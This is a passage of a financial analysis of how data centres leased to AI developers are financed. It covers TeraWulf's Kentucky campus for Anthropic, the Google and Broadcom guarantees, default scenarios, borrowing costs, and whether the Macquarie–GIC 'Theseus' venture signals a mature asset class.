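Riot expects to keep 80% to 90% of its rent after running costs. If TeraWulf keeps the same share, its first-year yield on cost will be 9.4% to 10.6%, counting the whole $6 billion as cost. The midpoint, 10%, is close to the 10.2% that the owners in the worked example needed from a tenant with weak credit. Theseus could probably ask for a similar yield, though a tenant with a dozen other landlords to choose from can bargain.

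### Who pays if Anthropic fails at Hawesville

In early December TeraWulf was preparing to sell about $5 billion of junk bonds and add about $1 billion of its own money, according to a Financial Times report relayed in *TeraWulf Plans $5 Billion Bond Sale* (Faisal, 2026). The Kentucky Public Service Commission's *TeraWulf Energy Plan Attachments* put the cost of the buildings and site works at only $3.5 billion to $4 billion. The rest of the money presumably pays for power equipment and interest until the rent starts. Anthropic will spend another $10 billion or so on the computers.

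Owners who supply a sixth of the money can earn a high return. At an assumed interest rate of 8%, TeraWulf would pay $400 million a year in interest and have $170 million to $240 million left in the first full year, before repaying any debt. That is a return of 17% to 24% on the owners' $1 billion. Few lenders would accept such a thin cushion from Anthropic's landlord without Google's support.

But Google is not liable yet. Its guarantee for each of the three leases takes effect only when the last data hall under that lease has opened, as Moadel (2026) explains in *TeraWulf Falls 4% Despite Google Backstop for $19 Billion Anthropic Leases*. TeraWulf expects to deliver the halls between late 2027 and the second quarter of 2028. If Anthropic failed before then, TeraWulf would lose its $1 billion first, and the bondholders would have a half-built campus and the project's unspent cash. They would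 also have some protection from the builder, Fluor, which has signed a contract for all three buildings.

If Anthropic stopped paying after the campus had opened, Google would start to pay, but TeraWulf has not published how much. 财联社's *谷歌将为TeraWulf项目中部分Anthropic义务提供兜底担保* (2026) describes the guarantee as covering part of Anthropic's obligations, and Google's earlier deals with TeraWulf suggest that this part may equal the amount TeraWulf borrows by selling bonds. At Lake Mariner, Google guaranteed $3.2 billion of the $6.7 billion that Fluidstack owes in rent, and TeraWulf sold $3.2 billion of bonds. For a site at Abernathy in Texas, Google guaranteed $1.3 billion out of $9.5 billion, according to Paul, Weiss' *TeraWulf Expands Data Center Partnership With Fluidstack*. TeraWulf sold $1.3 billion of bonds two months later.

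Google seems to guarantee only roughly what the lenders are owed. If it does the same at Hawesville, it will cover about $5 billion of the $19 billion. The lenders would get their money back, but TeraWulf would have to find another tenant to earn anything on its own $1 billion. Macquarie's clients and GIC would be in TeraWulf's position. A guarantee like this would help them mainly by making their debt cheaper, and would do much less to protect their equity.

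(Accounts of the guarantee differ. ServerNews' *Google выступит поручителем по кредиту TeraWulf при строительстве ЦОД для Anthropic* (2026) has Google paying if TeraWulf itself defaults on its debt. Moadel, who quotes TeraWulf's disclosure, has Google guaranteeing Anthropic's leases, which seems more likely.)

The guarantee can also end early. According to Faisal, Google is released once Anthropic has kept a solid investment-grade rating for three months, and TeraWulf expects Anthropic to reach that point in 2028. The last halls are due to open the same year, so Google might be liable for only a few months of a 20-year lease, or never become liable at all. Blackstone, however, has told investors that Anthropic may not get such a rating straight after its listing.

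This arrangement is sensible in one respect, because Google backs the rent for as long as the rating agencies consider Anthropic weak. The danger is that Anthropic gets a good rating and later loses it. If it got the rating in 2028 and ran out of cash in 2031, nobody would back the remaining 17 years of rent unless the contracts required Google to return.

Rating agencies have rated debt that Google supports lower than Google's own debt. Google has ratings of AA+ and Aa2, close to the top of the scale. Moody's and Fitch gave the Lake Mariner bonds junk ratings of Ba2 and BB, according to Bloomberg's *‘Google Backstop’ Adds New Twist to Data Center Financing Frenzy* (2025). Investors were less worried and placed more than $10 billion of orders for the $3.2 billion of bonds on sale.

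Google charges for its guarantees, and both Anthropic and TeraWulf pay it for the one at Hawesville. For the Lake Mariner guarantee, it received warrants to buy about 14% of TeraWulf in new shares for almost nothing, according to Paul, Weiss' *TeraWulf to Expand AI Hosting Agreements With Fluidstack*. 智东西's *锁定1276亿大单！谷歌出手担保，Anthropic算力提供方的巨型数据中心开建* (2026) puts TeraWulf's market value in early November at $5.84 billion, so a 14% stake would have been worth about $800 million, a quarter of the amount guaranteed. Share sales since 2025 have probably reduced Google's percentage, but the guarantee was still expensive.

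### Broadcom's guarantee of the chips

Broadcom, which designs and supplies the chips in the $35 billion deal, gave a different kind of promise. Quartz (2026) describes three groups of notes, which are loans that investors can trade. If Anthropic stops paying, the leasing company sells the chips. If the sale does not raise enough, Broadcom pays whatever the holders of the two senior groups are still owed. The promise does not cover the holders of the junior notes or the owners.

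Suppose, with invented figures, that Anthropic defaults when the company still owes $20 billion on the senior notes and $4.5 billion on the junior ones, and that the used chips sell for $12 billion. The senior lenders take the $12 billion and Broadcom pays them the other $8 billion. The junior lenders and the owners get nothing. If the chips had sold for $22 billion, Broadcom would have paid nothing and the junior lenders would have recovered $2 billion.

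The Next Web, citing Bloomberg, wrongly reported that Google guaranteed the $35 billion. Quartz names Broadcom as the guarantor, as does capefearadvisors, based on company filings. Capefearadvisors puts the guaranteed amount at $29 billion, while the senior notes Quartz describes add up to $30 billion. Google may guarantee the rent on buildings that hold the chips, which would explain the confusion.

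Broadcom sells the chips, and Google sells computing power to Anthropic and owns shares in it. An AI slump would weaken both companies just when lenders needed their support, though Google earns enough from its other businesses to pay $44 billion even then. Nvidia's possible $250 billion guarantee for OpenAI is more worrying because, although it equals about 5% of Nvidia's recent market value, that value depends on companies like OpenAI continuing to buy chips.

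### Who pays when there is no guarantor

The Virginia site leased only to CoreWeave has no known guarantor, and its owners borrowed at 9.25% in September. Too few of the bond terms are public to trace how each dollar would be divided in a default, but the worked example can stand in for it because its $840 million loan has the same interest rate.

When the tenant stops paying, the owners still owe the lenders about $6.5 million a month. Projects often keep a few months' interest in reserve. Once the reserve runs out, the owners must decide whether to pay the interest themselves while they look for a new tenant.

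Suppose finding a new tenant takes a year and that tenant pays 30% less rent. The owners would have to pay $78 million in interest, plus the empty building's upkeep. If buyers accept an 8% capitalisation rate, the owners' stake is still worth $105 million, so they should probably pay. If buyers want 9%, the stake is worth nothing, and the owners would do better to give the building to the lenders and lose only the $360 million they have already spent.

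The lenders then have to find a new tenant themselves or sell an empty building, probably for less than they are owed. They charge 9.25% partly because the owners can walk away like this.

Lending against a site can also be fairly safe when repayment depends on the tenant alone. Cipher Digital sold $810 million of bonds at 6.25% for a data centre in West Texas that Amazon has leased for 15 years, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Cipher Digital raises $810 million in junk bonds*. Few lenders worry that Amazon will go bankrupt, so their main concern once the building opens is that Amazon might leave when the lease ends.

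### Where Theseus might fit

Theseus would resemble the Hawesville deal if it had a guarantor and the Virginia deal if it did not. But investors would learn little from a press release saying only that Google supports the leases, because a guarantee that starts at completion and ends with a good credit rating leaves long periods uncovered. They would need to know when the guarantee starts, how much it covers and what ends it. They would also need to know the share of debt, whether the lease has an exit clause, and who the minority owner is. If that owner were Google or Amazon, it would have its own money at stake in the site and might help even without a formal guarantee.

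In the worked example, the owners pay 7.5% interest on $840 million with a guarantee and might pay 9.25% without one, which would add $14.7 million a year. They should therefore pay a guarantor no more than about 1.75% of the loan each year, unless the guarantee also protects their equity.

Macquarie's clients and GIC could also borrow less, a choice that a small company like TeraWulf lacks. If they paid for half of the $1.2 billion building themselves, interest at 9.25% would be $55.5 million a year, and rent could fall by almost half before it failed to cover the interest. But their return would be 8.75% a year instead of 12.5%. GIC, whose portfolio has earned 5.6% a year over 20 years, might accept that for a building with less debt. Macquarie's clients probably would not, since they also pay fees and could have had a 12.75% dividend from Applied Digital. The two owners may therefore disagree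 about whether to pay for a guarantee.

### How much money is coming in, and at what price

Companies around the world had raised about $335 billion of AI-related debt in 2026 by early July, more than twice as much as in the same period of 2025, according to Bloomberg figures cited in 金融界's *TeraWulf(WULF.US)拟融资35亿美元建设AI数据中心 首次进军杠杆贷款市场* (2026). The total includes borrowing by companies such as Amazon, so much of it has nothing to do with leased buildings. Data-centre owners raised far less in narrower markets. They sold $27 billion of securitisations (bonds repaid from the rents of finished data centres) in 2025, and $37 billion of junk bonds for American sites by late October 2026.

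Equity is harder to count because private investors seldom publish how much they put into each project. Infrastructure funds raised a record $250.7 billion in 2025, which shows that fund managers have a great deal to invest, but that money is for all kinds of infrastructure, not just data centres.

Lenders distinguish sharply between tenants. Four borrowers raised money in June 2026, when the ten-year government yield was near 4.4%:

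| Who the lenders mainly rely on | Interest rate | Percentage points above the government yield |
|---|---|---|
| Broadcom, for most of the senior chip notes | 5.75% | 1.4 |
| Amazon, at Cipher's Texas site | 6.25% | 1.9 |
| CoreWeave, at Applied Digital's site | 7% | 2.6 |
| Anthropic and its chips, for the junior notes | 8.5% | 4.1 |

The order is as expected, but the gaps reflect more than each tenant's credit. The junior notes are riskier than the senior ones even apart from the guarantee, because their holders are paid later. Chips also lose value faster than buildings.

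Timing has affected interest rates on these deals about as much as the tenant has. By August the owner of a site linked to Microsoft was paying 7.23%, more than CoreWeave's landlord had paid in June. Meta paid 7.5% on $12.55 billion of bonds for a site in Texas, half a percentage point more than on a similar recent project in Louisiana. Government yields also rose, but not by enough to explain all of the increase.

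Lenders have shown the same caution towards borrowers connected with Anthropic. In October they considered a $5 billion loan package for a Norwegian project that Anthropic backs. DiMauro and Hoffman (2026), in *Volta’s $5 billion debt deal is a pulse check*, saw signs of nervousness in the package's high interest rates and a provision tied to a credit rating. Lenders may be calmer since Anthropic's listing in November, which gave it far more cash.

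TeraWulf's bond sale should give a better idea of the rate Theseus would pay. It is the first large debt deal tied to Anthropic since the listing, and it had no price or rating when Faisal wrote on 4 December. TeraWulf's finance chief pointed to a yield of about 7% on the company's first project bonds, which paid 7.75% when it sold them in 2025. If the new bonds sell near that yield, Theseus could probably borrow at around 7% to 7.5% with a similar guarantee. A rate closer to 9% would mean lenders put little value on a guarantee that starts late and ends early.

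### Resales and returns

There is still no well-known sale of a finished data centre whose income depends on one AI developer. Macquarie's clients have sold two data-centre companies, and Digital Realty bought out Blackstone's share of three Virginia sites in June. These were large deals, but the buildings were let to big cloud companies or to many tenants.

The nearest example is Abernathy. TeraWulf agreed in July to sell its 50.1% of the project, in which it had invested about $450 million, to investors led by its partner Fluidstack. TeraWulf said only that the price was more than it had invested. The Energy Mag's *TeraWulf Expands AI Infrastructure With $9.5 Billion Fluidstack Joint Venture* (2025) reported that the site would open in the second half of 2026, so the buyers took over a project that was at most just opening. Fluidstack also already knew the project as a partner in it. The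 sale is good evidence that a developer can make money before collecting much rent, but very little evidence of what an outsider would pay for the building after five years.

The returns of infrastructure and pension investors are encouraging but hard to interpret. Infratil, a listed New Zealand company, owns almost half of CDC, which runs data centres in Australia and New Zealand. CDC's earnings before interest, tax and depreciation rose by 84% to A$339 million in the six months to September 2026, according to News Wire's *Infratil lifts earnings guidance* (2026), an AI-written article based on Infratil's results. CDC signed contracts for 625 MW in the same period, bringing its total to 1.1 GW.

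Infratil expects CDC to earn about A$2.2 billion a year from those contracts once it has built everything. That is about three times what CDC should earn in the current financial year, so much of CDC's value depends on unfinished buildings. Infratil's share of capital spending in the half-year was NZ$2.1 billion, about three times its share of earnings. It may sell NZ$1 billion or more of assets to help pay for construction.

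Infratil nevertheless reported a net loss of NZ$248 million, after CDC's estimated value rose so much that Infratil set aside NZ$256 million for performance fees to its outside manager. The final fee could still change because it depends on valuations at the end of the financial year, but Infratil's shareholders may have to pay for a gain that no sale has confirmed. Macquarie's clients should check whether their contracts also allow performance fees based on estimated gains.

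CPP Investments, GIC's Canadian partner in the Equinix venture, earned 12.2% on its real assets in the year to March 2026. Pension Pulse's *A Discussion With CPP Investments' CEO on Their Fiscal Year 2026 Results* reproduces a Bloomberg article that credits data centres and industrial property in the Asia-Pacific region. Real assets lifted the whole fund's return, which was 7.8%, but listed shares earned more, at 17.5%. The fund trailed its benchmark, which earned 13.2%, mainly because the benchmark holds more shares in large technology companies.

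CPP's chief executive, John Graham, said he was uncomfortable with how expensive such shares had become. Data centres let a cautious investor like CPP take part in the AI boom without paying those prices, but CPP is still exposed if the boom ends. It does not publish a separate return for data centres that would show how much it depends on them.

### Is this a mature asset class?

Jamshid Ehsani, a partner at Apollo, called AI computing "one of the most compelling new asset classes in finance" when his firm announced the chip deal. Apollo was selling about half of the deal's debt to other investors, so it had a reason to promote the market. An asset class is a group of investments similar enough to compare on price and risk. In a mature one, an outsider can find out the usual contract terms, past returns, resale prices and losses in bad years.

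| Sign of maturity | Data centres let to AI companies | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Standard contracts | Partial | Long leases in which the tenant brings the chips are common, but guarantees differ from deal to deal |
| Public prices for debt | Present | Rating agencies grade the bonds, and investors trade them |
| Published returns | Partial | Most figures mix AI sites with other data centres and rely on valuations |
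| Resale prices | Partial | Whole companies and cloud sites have sold, but hardly any finished sites with one AI developer as tenant |
| Losses through a downturn | Absent | No downturn has tested these buildings since AI companies began renting them on this scale |

The guarantees are the least standard part of these deals. Google has made three deals with TeraWulf in about 15 months. It took shares as payment for its guarantee at Lake Mariner and cash at Hawesville, and the share of the rent it guaranteed ranged from 14% at Abernathy to almost half at Lake Mariner. A bank would have to assess each contract from scratch.

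More deals could fill most of the gaps within a few years. Standard leases will probably come first, because lenders save money when every contract looks the same. But only a downturn can supply the missing record of losses. Lenders can look up how often loans to toll roads and power stations have failed and how much creditors recovered, but they have to guess for a data centre let to an AI developer. Their guesses moved by a percentage point or more between June and September.

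### Does patient money validate the sector?

Supporters can argue that investors like GIC would not commit money for decades without studying the risks. GIC has seen more of Anthropic than most landlords have, and Macquarie has built and sold data centres through several years of rapid change. Both could have invested in other infrastructure, such as toll roads, so their decision is some evidence that a careful investor can find acceptable terms.

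Macquarie and GIC's backing is weaker evidence about the market than it looks, because neither is neutral. Macquarie earns fees when it invests, and GIC already had billions in Anthropic shares. New investors don't necessarily add independent evidence either. If a pension fund joins because GIC did, and an insurer joins because the pension fund did, all three may be relying on the same research. The Theseus partners have also published no price, so nobody can tell whether they think AI data centres are a good investment in general or only negotiated a good deal for themselves.

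Sceptics see the arrival of large, patient investors as a sign that the best returns have gone. When more landlords compete for the same tenants, they accept lower rents. In the worked example, a fall in the yield on cost from 9% to 8% lowers the owners' yearly return from 12.5% to 9.2%, and their gain on a sale at a 7% capitalisation rate from 95% to 48%. Investors who need lower returns than others can push rents down in this way without making a mistake. GIC, for example, may be content with an 8% yield that makes the business unviable for investors who have to earn 12%.

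So far, rents do not support the sceptics' view. Anthropic's landlords at Hawesville and Rockdale seem to have agreed to first-year yields of around 10%, which is higher than one would expect if too much money were competing for too few tenants. But those landlords are small companies, and they took on construction risk that a larger landlord might charge less for. Competition from a landlord like Theseus could bring rents down.

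Lenders charged more in the autumn than in June, and some turned QTS away, which does not fit the sceptics' account either. Plentiful equity and expensive debt hurt new owners, who have to compete on rent while their interest costs rise. If the yield and the interest rate were both 8%, borrowing would add nothing to the owners' return.

On balance, the arrival of Macquarie and GIC is stronger evidence that money is available than that the investment is good. It makes construction more likely, because Anthropic now has a landlord that can pay for land and equipment before any bank will lend. The sale of a finished Theseus site would be better evidence of the investment's quality if the buyer paid more than the site had cost, had no shares in Anthropic and no fees to earn, and bought after Google or any other guarantor had dropped out. That buyer would be risking its own money on the building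 and the tenant alone.
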